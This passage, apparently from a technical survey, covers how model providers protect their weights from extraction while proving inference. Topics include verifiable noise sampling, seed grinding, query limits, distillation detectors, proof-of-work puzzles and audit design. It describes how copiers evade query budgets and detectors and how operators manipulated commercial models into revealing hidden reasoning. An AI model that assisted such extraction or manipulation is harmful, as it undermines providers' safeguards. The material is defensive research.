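Smoothing was much less effective against extraction. Jin and colleagues attacked a classifier of everyday objects by training a copy from its labels alone. As they increased the noise, the service and the copy both became less accurate, and they conclude that at least part of the protection came from making the service worse. They don't present smoothing as a defence against copying. A smoothed model still gives consistent answers, so a client can learn to copy it from enough examples. A provider that also had to prove its answers would need to prove all 100 runs of the model for each query.

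### Proving a noisy answer without exposing the exact one

Adding noise to the answer does not fix a proof that leaks, because the noise does not appear in the equations that the client gets from unmasked openings. It also does not change the rows of weights that the provider opens in the path check.

A zero-knowledge proof can also undo the noise if the public part of its statement includes the exact score f_θ(x) or the noise itself, which the client can subtract. In the linear model, a client who receives a noisy answer of 6.08 and a published noise value of 0.08 recovers the exact score of 6, and three such answers determine the weights. The client can also compute the noise if the provider publishes the seed used to generate it or derives it from the query by a public rule.

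The exact score, the noise and its seed therefore all belong in the witness. Any commitment to them needs blinding, because a client could otherwise find a 16-bit score by testing every possible value. NanoZK's simplified chain of hashes would allow this attack on a model that computes a single score.

With a properly built statement, the guarantees of the noise and the proof combine. Let δ be the zero-knowledge error of one proof, and let E be the total privacy parameter of the noisy answers to q queries. For neighbouring models θ and θ′, and any efficient test of everything the client receives,

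Pr[test accepts under θ] ≤ e^E · Pr[test accepts under θ′] + (1 + e^E)·qδ

plus a small term for the commitment's hiding error. To see why, replace the real proofs under θ with simulated ones, which changes the probability by at most qδ. The client's view now depends only on the noisy answers and the commitment, so switching to θ′ costs a factor of e^E. Putting the real proofs back adds another qδ, which the same factor multiplies. With E = 5, a million queries and δ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the added error is about 2⁻⁷³. The proofs cost the provider almost nothing in privacy, and nearly all of the leakage comes from E.

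Defences that add noise to only some answers have a further weakness: they must hide from the client which answers are noisy. BDPL adds noise when a query is within a distance Δ of the boundary. If the provider used a different circuit for those queries, the client could work out where the boundary was from the type of proof, even if every label were random. Response times can leak the same information. BDPL's check can stop as soon as one shifted query gets a different label, but it must try every shifted query when the original is far from the boundary. For a model with 113 inputs, that can mean 226 extra runs of the model, so slow answers would reveal which queries are outside the zone.

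To hide this, the provider would have to run and prove all 226 checks for every query, and use a single circuit that secretly selects the true or randomised label. Adding noise to every answer takes much less computation to prove, because the circuit needs only one run of the model and one addition, plus whatever is needed to show that the provider drew the noise honestly.

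## Proving that the noise was drawn correctly

A proof of inference normally shows that y = f_θ(x). Once the provider adds noise, that equation no longer holds, so the proof has to allow some difference between the answer and the model's output. If it allows a difference of any size, it guarantees nothing about the answer. For example, the linear model with weights (2, −1, 4) gives 6 on the query (1, 0, 1), but a provider that wants to answer 100 could claim that it drew noise of 94.

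*Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) describes the same problem for published statistics. A dishonest publisher can bias a result and blame the noise, and nobody can check this because revealing the noise would undo the protection it gives.

Research on this problem also addresses the opposite fraud, in which a company adds too little noise to protect other people's data. A provider that adds noise to protect its own weights has no reason to add too little, so its clients mainly need to know that it isn't using the noise to change answers. The provider may still want to check its own software. Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*, cite their finding that someone can put an undetectable backdoor in a differential privacy library and weaken its protection as much as they like.

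### What the provider has to prove

A proof can show that a stated rule produced a number from a particular starting value, called a *seed*, but not that the number is random. The provider therefore commits to a secret key k as well as to the weights, and proves the statement "I know θ, r, k and ρ such that c = Com(θ; r), c′ = Com(k; ρ) and y = f_θ(x) + Sample(F_k(x))."

F is a *pseudorandom function*, which turns the key and the query into bits that look random to anyone without the key. Sample is a public rule that turns those bits into noise with the declared distribution. The client sees c, c′, x, y and the rule. The key, the noise and the exact score stay in the witness.

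As with the weights, the proof needs knowledge soundness, because for almost any answer y, some key would produce noise that makes the equation true. Knowledge soundness holds the provider to the key it committed to, but doesn't show that the provider chose that key fairly.

### Who chooses the seed

If the provider picks a new seed for each answer, it can keep trying seeds until it likes the result, which cryptographers call *grinding*. Suppose the noise is a whole number e with probability proportional to exp(−|e|). To answer 9 instead of 6, the provider needs e = 3, which has a probability of 2.3%, so it needs about 43 attempts on average. It has to prove only the last one, so the search takes very little computation.

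In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues measured the effect of grinding on training, where the seed determines things like the starting weights and the order of the data. They trained 1,000 models that differed only in their seeds. By choosing among these models, a dishonest trainer could reverse up to 13.4% of confident predictions, and any of them would pass a proof of correct training.

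A key committed in advance prevents the provider from choosing the noise after it sees the query. It also gives repeated queries the same noise, so a client can't average the noise away. But the provider can still try many keys before committing and keep the one whose noise suits it best on queries it expects, such as the questions in a public benchmark. Suppose a model answers all 1,000 questions correctly and the noise makes each answer wrong with probability 10%. A typical key gives a score of about 900, while the best of a million keys gives about 940. A permanent key is also a risk to the provider, because anyone who steals it can remove the noise from every answer they have stored.

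The client can prevent grinding by contributing to the seed. In Sun and He's protocol, the party that adds the noise commits to a secret seed σ, the verifier (here the client) replies with a random φ, and the noise comes from σ + φ. The sum is random as long as either side chose its part at random, and the verifier can't compute the noise without σ.

If a model service used fresh contributions for every answer, repeated queries would get new noise, which a client could average away. The provider could also compute the noise, report a network error if it disliked the result, and get another draw when the client tried again. Biswas and Cormode don't count early exit as a breach, since the other side notices it and discards the output. That is less reassuring in a commercial service, where some requests fail anyway.

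The provider can avoid both problems by using outside randomness only once. It commits to k before the service opens. A public source then publishes a random φ, and all later noise comes from a key that combines k and φ. Tan and colleagues object that such a source, called a *randomness beacon*, adds an outside dependency. The service also needs a public log of commitments, or the provider could restart with new keys until it got one it liked.

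| Source of the seed | Can the provider select the noise? | Do repeated queries get new noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, for each answer | yes | yes |
| Key committed in advance | for queries it can predict | no |
| Provider and client, for each answer | only by refusing to answer | yes |
| Committed key and one public random value | only by restarting with a new key | no |

The proof still needs outside randomness even if the provider hashes its commitment. Tan and colleagues note that a prover can change the randomness inside a commitment to its training data and hash it again, as often as it likes. The blinding that hides a provider's weights would let the provider do the same with its commitment to the weights.

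In *VeriDP*, a system for proving private training, Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues derive the seed by combining k with a hash of Com(k) and details of the training step. They say this prevents grinding, but a prover can still try many values of k before publishing a commitment. They recommend measures against the remaining risk, including a public log and a randomness beacon.

### A protocol with shared coin tosses

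Biswas and Cormode's protocol shows how two parties can produce noise that both trust but only one of them knows. The noise is the number of 1s among n fair coin tosses. With one provider and one client, the protocol has six steps:

1. The provider picks n secret bits and sends the client a hiding commitment to each.
2. The provider proves in zero-knowledge that each commitment contains 0 or 1.
3. The two sides toss n public coins. For each toss, both commit to a random number and then reveal it, and the sum of the two numbers decides the result.
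4. The provider flips each secret bit whose public coin came up 1. The number of 1s in the new list is the noise.
5. The provider sends the noisy answer y and a number z that combines the randomness from all the commitments.
6. The client flips the same bits inside their commitments. If C is a Pedersen commitment to v, then g/C is a commitment to 1 − v. The client multiplies all the results by a commitment to the exact answer, and checks that the product equals Com(y; z).

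Suppose n = 4 and the exact answer is 6. The provider's secret bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the public coins are 0, 1, 1, 0. The provider flips the second and third bits, where the coins are 1, and gets 1, 1, 0, 1, so the noise is 3 and the provider sends 9. The average noise is 2, so the client subtracts 2 and gets an estimate of 7. The client knows which bits the provider flipped but not their values, so as far as it can tell, the noise could be anything from 0 to 4.

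Omitting or reordering the early steps would let the provider cheat. If the public coins came before the commitments, it could choose secret bits that gave any noise from 0 to n. Without the proof in step 2, it could commit to 94 instead of a bit. If it tossed the public coins alone, it could grind, tossing them again until it got the noise it wanted. Even in the full protocol, the provider knows the noise after step 3 and can abort the protocol. Each run also uses new coins, so a client who repeats a query gets new noise each time and can average the answers to reduce it.

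The protocol was designed to count people's records, not to run a model. People commit to their own records, and anyone can multiply those commitments to get a commitment to the exact count. A model's output is not a simple sum of committed values, so a provider would also need a zero-knowledge proof that the commitment in step 6 contains f_θ(x).

Biswas and Cormode also prove that no protocol of this kind can be secure against both a prover and a verifier with unlimited computing power. If two parties could create a secret random bit that both trusted, they could reveal it and have a fair public coin. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible without limits on computing power. They use Pedersen commitments, so the soundness of their protocol depends on the prover having limited computing power.

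The number of coins depends on the privacy parameter:

ε = 10·√(ln(2/δ′)/n)

The protocol needs about 1,220 coins for ε = 1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, and a hundred times as many for ε = 0.1. In a test with 262,144 coins on an Apple M1 computer, the prover took 6.6 seconds to prove that the commitments contained bits, and the verifier took 6.7 seconds to check the proof. Tossing the public coins took another 5 seconds.

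The formula assumes that neighbouring inputs change the exact result by at most 1. A provider can ensure this by rounding its scores to steps the size of the sensitivity. But the noise from 1,220 coins then has a standard deviation of about 17 steps, compared with only 1.4 for whole-number Laplace noise with ε = 1.

### Sampling noise with whole numbers

Sun and He show how to sample this smaller noise inside a circuit. They draw two non-negative random numbers and subtract one from the other. Each number has a *geometric* distribution, which means that every value is less likely than the previous one by the same factor. The binary digits of such a number are independent, so the circuit can draw them one at a time. The digit worth 2ⁱ is 1 with probability

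pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(2ⁱ·ε/Δ))

where Δ is the sensitivity. For ε/Δ = 1, the first three probabilities are 0.269, 0.119 and 0.018. To draw the digits, the circuit takes a random number from 0 to 255 for each and compares it with a threshold, here 69, 31 and 5. The digit is 1 if the random number is below the threshold. Suppose the first three random numbers are 50, 200 and 3. The digits are 1, 0 and 1, which stand for 1 + 4 = 5. If the next three are 120, 12 and 90, the digits are 0, 1 and 0, which stand for 2. The noise is 5 − 2 = 3.

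Rounding the thresholds changes the probabilities slightly. Sun and He adjust each threshold to make up for the rounding of earlier ones, and use enough random bits to keep the total ε within 5% of its target. They stop adding digits once the resulting failure probability δ′ falls below a chosen limit, 10⁻¹⁰ in their tests. For ε/Δ = 1, this takes five digits, so the noise always lies between −31 and 31.

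The random bits come from a test whose result takes little computation to prove. Starting from a seed s, the circuit checks whether s, s + 1, s + 2 and so on are squares in the finite field, and records 1 for a square and 0 otherwise. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is a square because 3² = 9 = 2. To show that 5 is not a square, the prover multiplies it by 3, a known non-square, and gives a square root of the product. Here the product is 15 = 1, and 1 is a square root of it.

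This test would be unsafe in a service that reused σ. Seeds s and s + 1 produce the same bits, shifted by one place, so a client who sent φ and then φ + 1 would get two closely related noise values. A provider that used this sampler with a permanent key would have to use a stronger pseudorandom function to derive a separate seed for each query.

In Sun and He's tests, their method was between 50 and about 4 million times as fast as Biswas and Cormode's at proving that the noise was drawn correctly, with the largest gains at small ε. The upper figure is less certain because they estimated the older protocol's longest running times instead of measuring them. The older protocol needed more than 30 minutes for a single value at ε = 0.001, because the number of coins grows quickly as ε falls.

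Whole numbers also avoid a security problem with floating-point noise. Floating-point numbers are unevenly spaced, so a noise generator can produce some values but not others. Suppose a generator can return 0.11 but never 0.10, and a client receives the answer 6.11. The exact score could be 6.00, but the client can rule out 6.01. Even one such case breaks the guarantee of differential privacy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues cite earlier attacks that exploited rounding in this way, and others that used how long the noise took to generate.

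VeriDP uses fixed-point numbers, which are whole-number multiples of 2⁻ᶠ for a public precision f. It produces Gaussian noise with the *Box–Muller transform*, which computes √(−2 ln U₁)·cos(2πU₂) from two uniform random numbers U₁ and U₂. The circuit approximates the logarithm and the square root with polynomials and looks up the cosine in a 256-entry table.

VeriDP's privacy argument for this sampler has a gap. Abdolmaleki and colleagues reason that because each noise value is very close to an ideal one, the two distributions are close in *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. That distance is actually 1, the maximum, because the circuit always returns a multiple of 2⁻ᶠ and ideal Gaussian noise does so with probability zero. A fixed-point sampler also has to produce every multiple in its range with nearly the right probability,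 or a client can use the missing values to rule out scores, as before. Sun and He avoid the gap by bounding the ratios between probabilities directly.

Proving that the noise was drawn correctly adds little to the total time. In VeriDP's tests on a single processor core, it took 1.5 of 53 seconds for a network with about 102,000 parameters, and 185 of 5,163 seconds for one with 11.2 million. That is less than a microsecond per noise value. A service that adds noise to a few scores per answer would spend far more time proving the model's output than proving the noise.

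### What the published systems prove

No published system appears to prove inference with noise added to protect the model's weights. Existing systems prove that someone trained a model privately or published a private statistic. Some of their parts would suit a model service.

The earliest work concerned statistics. VerDP, a 2015 system described in *PAC to the Future* (Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026), proves the results of differentially private database queries. *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (Munilla Garrido, Babel and Sedlmeir, 2022) comes closer to the per-query case. It proves the correctness of a single noisy answer, such as a person's age taken from a digitally signed identity card, and bounds the errors that finite-field arithmetic introduces.

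Repetto and colleagues' own system proves noisy results from databases and from two simple machine-learning methods. It uses *PAC privacy*, which limits how well an attacker can reconstruct the secret data and often needs less noise than differential privacy. In their main algorithm, the prover supplies the seed as a private input, and the circuit doesn't tie it to an earlier commitment or to the client. A model service using this algorithm would need to add such a link to prevent grinding.

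Confidential-DPproof (2024) covers a whole DP-SGD training run, and an auditor helps choose the seed. VeriDP (2026) proves each training step and combines the results into one proof of about 4 KB, which takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to check. Proving 20 batches for its largest network took 86 minutes.

In their 2024 paper *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Machine Learning*, Ray and El Jazmi proved the private training of a linear regression on 60,000 records. The proof took 55 minutes to make on a laptop GPU and 47 seconds to check. But only 10,000 of the records were original, and the researchers copied these at random to reach 60,000. They also split the data into 343 blocks of about 175 records, proved a separate regression for each block and averaged the results.

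The copying did not affect the goal of measuring running time, but it would weaken the privacy of a real dataset. Each block has ε = 2, so a person whose record appears six times could have a total ε of 12 under basic composition. In this setting the client also receives the trained model, so the proof does not keep the model's weights secret.

| Work | What it proves | Could it serve per-query answers? |
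|---|---|---|
| Biswas and Cormode | noisy counts | yes, with an added proof of inference |
| Sun and He | noisy counts from several servers | yes, by adding the sampler to an inference circuit |
| Munilla Garrido and colleagues | a noisy answer about one person | the form fits, but there is no model |
| Repetto and colleagues | noisy statistics and simple models | only with a better way to choose the seed |
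| Ray and El Jazmi | private training of a linear regression | no |
| Abdolmaleki and colleagues | private training of neural networks | no, although a service could adapt the noise circuit |

A provider might also consider making the proof itself differentially private rather than zero-knowledge, so that each proof leaks a small, bounded amount. Sun and He show that this is possible in a simple case. They bias the prover's randomness in a zero-knowledge proof that a person's secret value is 0 or 1, so the proof leaks up to ε′ and the total privacy parameter rises from ε to ε + ε′. They leave open whether such proofs could be faster. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) begins a more general study of differentially private proofs, but for properties of probability distributions. Neither work applies the idea to model weights.

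It would suit a model service poorly, because the leaks add up. If each proof had ε′ = 0.001, a million proofs would have a total ε′ of about 5.8 even under the tighter composition rule, at δ′ = 10⁻⁵. A leaky proof would have to take much less computation than a zero-knowledge one to justify that leakage.

### What the client gives up

A client who receives a proof of exact inference knows that the model's answer to (1, 0, 1) is 6. With the five-digit noise described above, the client might receive 9 and a proof that the exact answer lies between −22 and 40. The client learns more from the declared distribution, under which about 97% of answers are within 3 of the exact one. But about 66 in a million honest answers are off by 10 or more, and the client can't tell which.

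Suppose a bank uses a noisy model to score loan applications, and the noise moves an applicant from just above the threshold to just below it. The proof shows that the bank followed its declared procedure, but the model would have approved the loan without the noise. If the noise comes from a fixed key, repeating the query won't help, because it returns the same answer.

Clients who care more about the size of the error than its distribution could ask for a simpler proof, which shows only that the noise lies between −B and B for some small B. This proof needs no seed or sampling circuit. However, the provider could then choose any value in that range, and might shift every answer in its own favor.

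A proof of the full distribution rules out such a bias, so the proof is more useful for audits than for individual decisions. If an auditor averages the scores from 1,000 different queries, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 changes the average by only about 0.04.

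## Limiting queries, outputs and who receives proofs

Besides adding noise, a provider can protect its weights by returning less detail, answering fewer queries, charging more for informative ones, or restricting who receives the proofs.

### Proving a label without revealing the scores

A service that returns only a label needs a proof whose public values don't include the scores. Suppose a classifier gives a picture the scores 412 for cat, 387 for dog and 95 for fox. If the provider proves that the committed model produces these three public scores, the client receives all of them even if the app displays only "cat", because it needs every public value to check the proof.

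The provider can instead move the list of scores, z, into the witness and prove the statement "I know θ, r and z such that c = Com(θ; r), z = f_θ(x), and no entry of z is larger than the one for cat." The circuit needs two more conditions:

- z_cat − z_dog appears in a public table holding 0, 1, 2, …, B
- z_cat − z_fox appears in the same table

The differences are 25 and 317, so both conditions hold. If the provider claimed "dog", one difference would be −25, which is not in the table. The client sees c, x and "cat", but not the margin. The statement also needs a rule for ties, or the provider could pick any of the tied labels.

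To publish a score rounded to the nearest hundred, the provider proves that z = 100y + e, where z is the exact score, y is the published value and e is between −50 and 49. For cat, z = 412, so y = 4 and e = 12, and the client sees only y. The provider keeps e secret because the client could use it to work out the exact score. The limits on e prevent the provider from claiming a false value, such as y = 9 with e = −488.

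The same approach works for benchmark results. South and colleagues warn that a published bundle of separate proofs contains the model's answer to every question, and that someone could use these answers to train a copy. They propose an extra circuit that checks all the proofs and makes only the accuracy public. For 1,000 questions with ten possible answers each, the answers can carry up to 3,322 bits. The number of correct answers carries fewer than 10 bits, and a pass or fail carries one.

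Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a provider may want to hide that reasoning too. A proof for a single token normally treats the preceding text as public, so a client would need the reasoning to check the proof. To hide it, the provider has to prove the whole reply at once and keep the reasoning in the witness.

OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) describes OpenAI's test of how much hiding a model's reasoning hinders copying. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, one with the teacher's exact reasoning and the other with the summaries that ordinary users get. After initial fine-tuning, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it stayed ahead only at the largest computing budget tested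 and did worse at smaller ones, so summaries are still useful to a copier.

The hidden text can also leak through the answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated the company's models into reproducing protected reasoning, without breaking any encryption. OKdiario reports an internal test in which automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new safeguards.

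### How copiers get around query limits

A *query budget* caps the number of queries an account can send in a given period. With a limit of 10,000 a month, one account would need 25 years to send the 3 million queries that recovered a network with 100,000 weights. A client with 300 accounts could send them in a month.

Copiers of commercial models use many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns by the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to distill Anthropic's model, Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. The companies sent more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A query limit low enough to stop such an account would also stop many ordinary developers.

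According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries to Copy* (2026), one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying queries with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Some copiers can get a model's answers without an account. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies have bought logs of other people's conversations with US companies' models. Those people were ordinary customers who stayed within their limits, so neither a budget nor a detector would have flagged them.

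### What detectors catch and miss

Detectors look for patterns that ordinary customers don't produce. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier defences, including PRADA, a 2019 detector that measures the distances between a client's queries. PRADA relies on the assumption that these distances follow a normal distribution for honest clients, while attackers also send artificial queries that lie unusually close together. It does not generalise to attackers who send only natural data, such as ordinary photographs.

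Such a detector should easily spot the layer-by-layer attacks on ReLU networks, because they use many nearly identical queries. A client who trains a copy on realistic queries is much harder to recognise.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists the main measures: controls on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and bans and usage caps for persistent offenders. The classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, so a service with a billion legitimate requests could still block up to a million of them.

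Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the evidence comes from internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold. The company has banned some accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign. It detected earlier campaigns more slowly. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges in all. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

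*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. A provider that proves each answer can't do this secretly. It can refuse to answer, but the copier then knows that the provider has noticed. The agencies report that copiers switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. If the provider proves answers only on request, a copier can ask for a few proofs to check whether its data are genuine.

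### Making informative queries expensive

Dziedzic and colleagues proposed a defence that leaves the answers unchanged but makes clients do computation before receiving them. The server sends a random string, and the client must find an ending that makes the hash of the combined string start with k zero bits. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, or about a million for k = 20, while the server can check the result with a single hash. Such a puzzle is called a *proof of work* and is unrelated to proofs of inference.

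The puzzles become harder for clients whose queries seem to reveal more. To measure this, the provider divides its training data among many *teacher* models, which vote on the answer to each query. If nearly all of them agree, changing one training record would hardly affect the result, so the answer has a low privacy cost. With two labels, the chance that random noise reverses the vote is

½ · erfc(g / 2σ)

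where g is the gap between the vote counts, σ sets the amount of noise, and erfc is the complementary error function. With 250 teachers and σ = 10, noise almost never reverses a vote of 240 to 10, but it reverses a vote of 130 to 120 about 24% of the time. The second query therefore costs more.

The server adds up the privacy loss from each account's queries and compares the total with the one expected from an ordinary user after the same number of queries. If the two differ by x, the time needed to solve the puzzle grows as 1.0075ˣ, so it doubles whenever x rises by about 93.

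Dziedzic and colleagues summarise the effect as up to 100 times more work for copiers and less than twice as much for ordinary users. Their detailed results vary much more than this summary suggests. The table shows four of these results for a handwritten-digit classifier that was 99.4% accurate.

| Queries sent | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy trained on the answers |
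|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 digits, as an ordinary user might send | 73.6 s | 83.9 s | 98.4% |
| 10,000 unrelated photographs | 73.6 s | 21,283 s | 98.7% |
| 2 million artificial images | 14,375 s | 276,904 s | 95.2% |
| 8,000 digits, plus 8,000 unlabelled ones for training | 58.9 s | 67.1 s | 99.5% |

The copier in the last row, who had realistic data, produced the best copy and needed only 14% more time. The defence mainly slows copiers who lack such data. Even for them, 21,283 seconds is only about six hours of computing, which would cost about 30 cents at 5 cents per processor-hour.

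Splitting the queries among accounts also weakens the defence. The growth factor is about 1,760 for one account with x = 1,000, but only about 2.1 for each of ten accounts with x = 100. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that the attacker must still solve puzzles for every account. However, the total computation is far lower, because the computation required of each account grows exponentially with x. They suggest setting the computation required for each query separately, whoever sends it, but leave this to future work.

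The privacy measure also falls short here because it tracks what the answers reveal about training records, not weights. A provider would have to train 50 to 250 teacher models, as in these tests, which would be impractical for a large language model.

According to Clubic, Anthropic has billed clients since 24 September 2026 for some of the requests that its safeguards block, even though the clients receive no answer. This makes repeated extraction attempts more expensive, but legitimate users also pay when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake. The charge depends on whether a query looks like an attempt to copy the model, not on how much its answer would reveal.

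### Public proofs pool what clients learn

If a provider posts its proofs publicly, a query limit for each client no longer limits what one observer can learn, because anyone checking a proof needs the query and the answer. If 500 clients each send 1,000 queries, an observer can collect 500,000 query-answer pairs without sending a single query. If the provider adds noise to its answers, the total privacy parameter must also cover all 500,000.

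Posting proofs publicly is most dangerous when the proofs leak information about the weights. With Sable, revealing a closed model takes roughly 19,000 proofs, which 19 clients could supply by posting 1,000 each.

Sending each proof privately doesn't fully solve the problem, because clients can share or sell what they receive. Proofs may also make stolen or resold logs more valuable by letting a buyer check that the answers are genuine.

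A *designated-verifier proof* convinces only one client. Suppose client A has a public key and a matching secret key. The provider proves in zero-knowledge that at least one of two claims is true:

- y = f_θ(x), for the weights in the commitment c
- the prover knows A's secret key

A knows that nobody else has the secret key, so A can conclude that the answer is genuine. A buyer can't, because A could have used the key to make a valid proof for any answer. When A registers, the provider should require proof that A knows the secret key. Otherwise A could let the buyer create the keys and withhold the secret one from A, and the buyer would then know that A could not have forged the proofs.

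These proofs hide the weights no better than ordinary zero-knowledge proofs, and they don't stop accomplices who trust one another from pooling their answers. The drawback for honest clients is that they can't use the proof to convince a court or regulator that an answer came from the committed model.

### Choosing which answers to prove

A provider can answer first and prove the answer later, which South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". It can prove every answer this way or only those that clients challenge. Clients may challenge suspicious answers or pick answers at random.

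Random challenges catch regular cheating with few proofs. If 1% of the answers come from a substitute model and differ from what the committed model would have produced, 300 random challenges have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The provider must not know which answers clients will challenge, or it could use the committed model only for those. It also has to sign each answer when it sends it, so that neither side can later claim the answer was different.

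South and colleagues suggest charging clients for challenges and rewarding those who expose a false answer. If a proof costs c and a challenge succeeds with probability p, a reward of c/p covers the client's costs on average. At Sable's 6.4 cents per request and a 1% chance of success, the reward would be $6.40.

A proof made after the answer is given provides slightly weaker assurance. It shows that the provider has the committed model and that this model can produce the answer, but not that the provider used it at the time. A substitute model that happened to give the same answer would pass. South and colleagues consider this guarantee good enough in practice if clients challenge a varied enough set of answers.

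The choice of who receives proofs hardly affects how much clients learn about the weights if the proofs are zero-knowledge, since clients have the answers either way, but it matters a lot if the proofs are leaky. An attacker can challenge every answer unless the provider limits challenges. Charging for proofs at cost would not deter an attacker, since 19,000 Sable proofs at 6.4 cents each would cost about $1,200.

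A provider can also send its proofs only to an appointed auditor, who checks them and tells clients the result. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) distinguishes arrangements like this, in which the auditor may even have access to the training data, from certification between parties that don't trust each other. If the provider trusts the auditor with the weights, it could send faster proofs that leak information about them, but clients would have to trust the auditor too.

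| Who receives proofs | What clients can be sure of | Main risk to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, for all answers | every answer is correct | one observer can collect all the answers |
| Each client, on demand | the challenged answers are correct | attackers may challenge everything |
| Each client, for a random sample | frequent cheating is unlikely | fewer proofs, but the same answers |
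| An appointed auditor | the auditor found no fault | the auditor's records may leak |
| One designated client per proof | that client's answers are correct | accomplices can still share answers |

### Why auditors need many fresh queries

Owners want few people to question their models closely, but auditors need to ask many questions that the owner can't predict. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when the provider knows the questions in advance.

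Suppose an insurer wants to deny most claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. It adds each claim in the audit set to its training data with the correct label, along with slightly altered copies labelled "deny". If a claim for $500 from a 40-year-old deserves approval, the copies might have amounts of $499.99 and $500.01, or ages of 39.99 and 40.01. A decision tree trained on this data gets the audit claims right and denies nearly everything else.

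The insurer can honestly prove that it trained the model on the committed data, that the model passed the audit, and that it still uses the same model. In one experiment, a model was more than 99% accurate in the audit but less than 30% accurate on new examples of the same kind. The attack still worked when the provider knew only a small part of the audit set. By adding extra copies of the audit examples, the provider could also pass a standard statistical test for differences between the training and audit data. The main experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary.

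Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Several of the papers either don't specify when the provider sees the audit data or suggest using public datasets. The cryptography in these schemes is sound, but it certifies performance on only one dataset.

Their remedy is a fixed order of steps. The provider commits to the model, the auditor then draws fresh test examples at random, and the provider proves the result on them. If the auditor tests n examples and allows a margin δ, the probability of a wrong verdict is at most

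2e^(−2nδ²)

Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and sets the margin δ to 2%. It then passes any model that gets no more than 7% of the test examples wrong. With 10,000 examples, a model with a true error rate of 5% or less has at most a 0.07% chance of failing, and one with a true error rate above 9% has at most the same chance of passing. Halving δ to 1% while keeping these bounds takes 40,000 examples. The provider sees the examples during the audit, so the auditor needs new ones for each audit.

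In tests by Dziedzic and colleagues, 8,000 answers were enough to train a copy of the digit classifier as accurate as the original. The protocol of Luck and colleagues keeps individual answers in the witness, which the auditor doesn't see. An auditor can therefore test 40,000 examples and learn only one bit about the model, which is whether it passed. However, these proofs require extra computation. At Sable's rates, proving 10,000 answers would cost about $640, even without zero-knowledge.

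*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that allows more varied questions. The provider commits to its training data and weights and proves that the training produced those weights. A user then proposes a function F of the data and weights, such as one that checks whether the data include a copyrighted work. The provider publishes the output of F with a proof that anyone can check. The paper reports audit costs as low as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against manipulated training data, so the insurer's method would still work if the insurer knew the test examples before committing.

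Providers also have to check each F before they run it. A function that returns the model's first weight reveals it, no matter how good the proof is. Functions that look harmless can also leak information when a user combines their results. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 examples right, and 901 after the user adds one more, the user knows that the model answered the new one correctly. By repeating this, a user could recover individual answers that the totals were meant to hide. Audits therefore need a budget too, or a rule that the examples be drawn at random.

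Auditors object that a fixed test finds only the problems it measures. South and colleagues give the example of a face recogniser whose overall accuracy hides much worse results for some groups. A later auditor with the full outputs could discover this even if nobody had thought to test for it. Auditors who look for dangerous behaviour also need to read each answer before choosing the next question. To the provider, such an auditor can look much like someone trying to copy the model, and a provider that decides who may ask many questions can exclude its critics.

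The two kinds of access can be combined. An appointed auditor with a generous query limit can explore the model under a confidentiality agreement. If the auditor suspects a problem, it can write a fixed test for it. The provider can then run the test on fresh examples and prove the result to everyone without revealing the individual answers.
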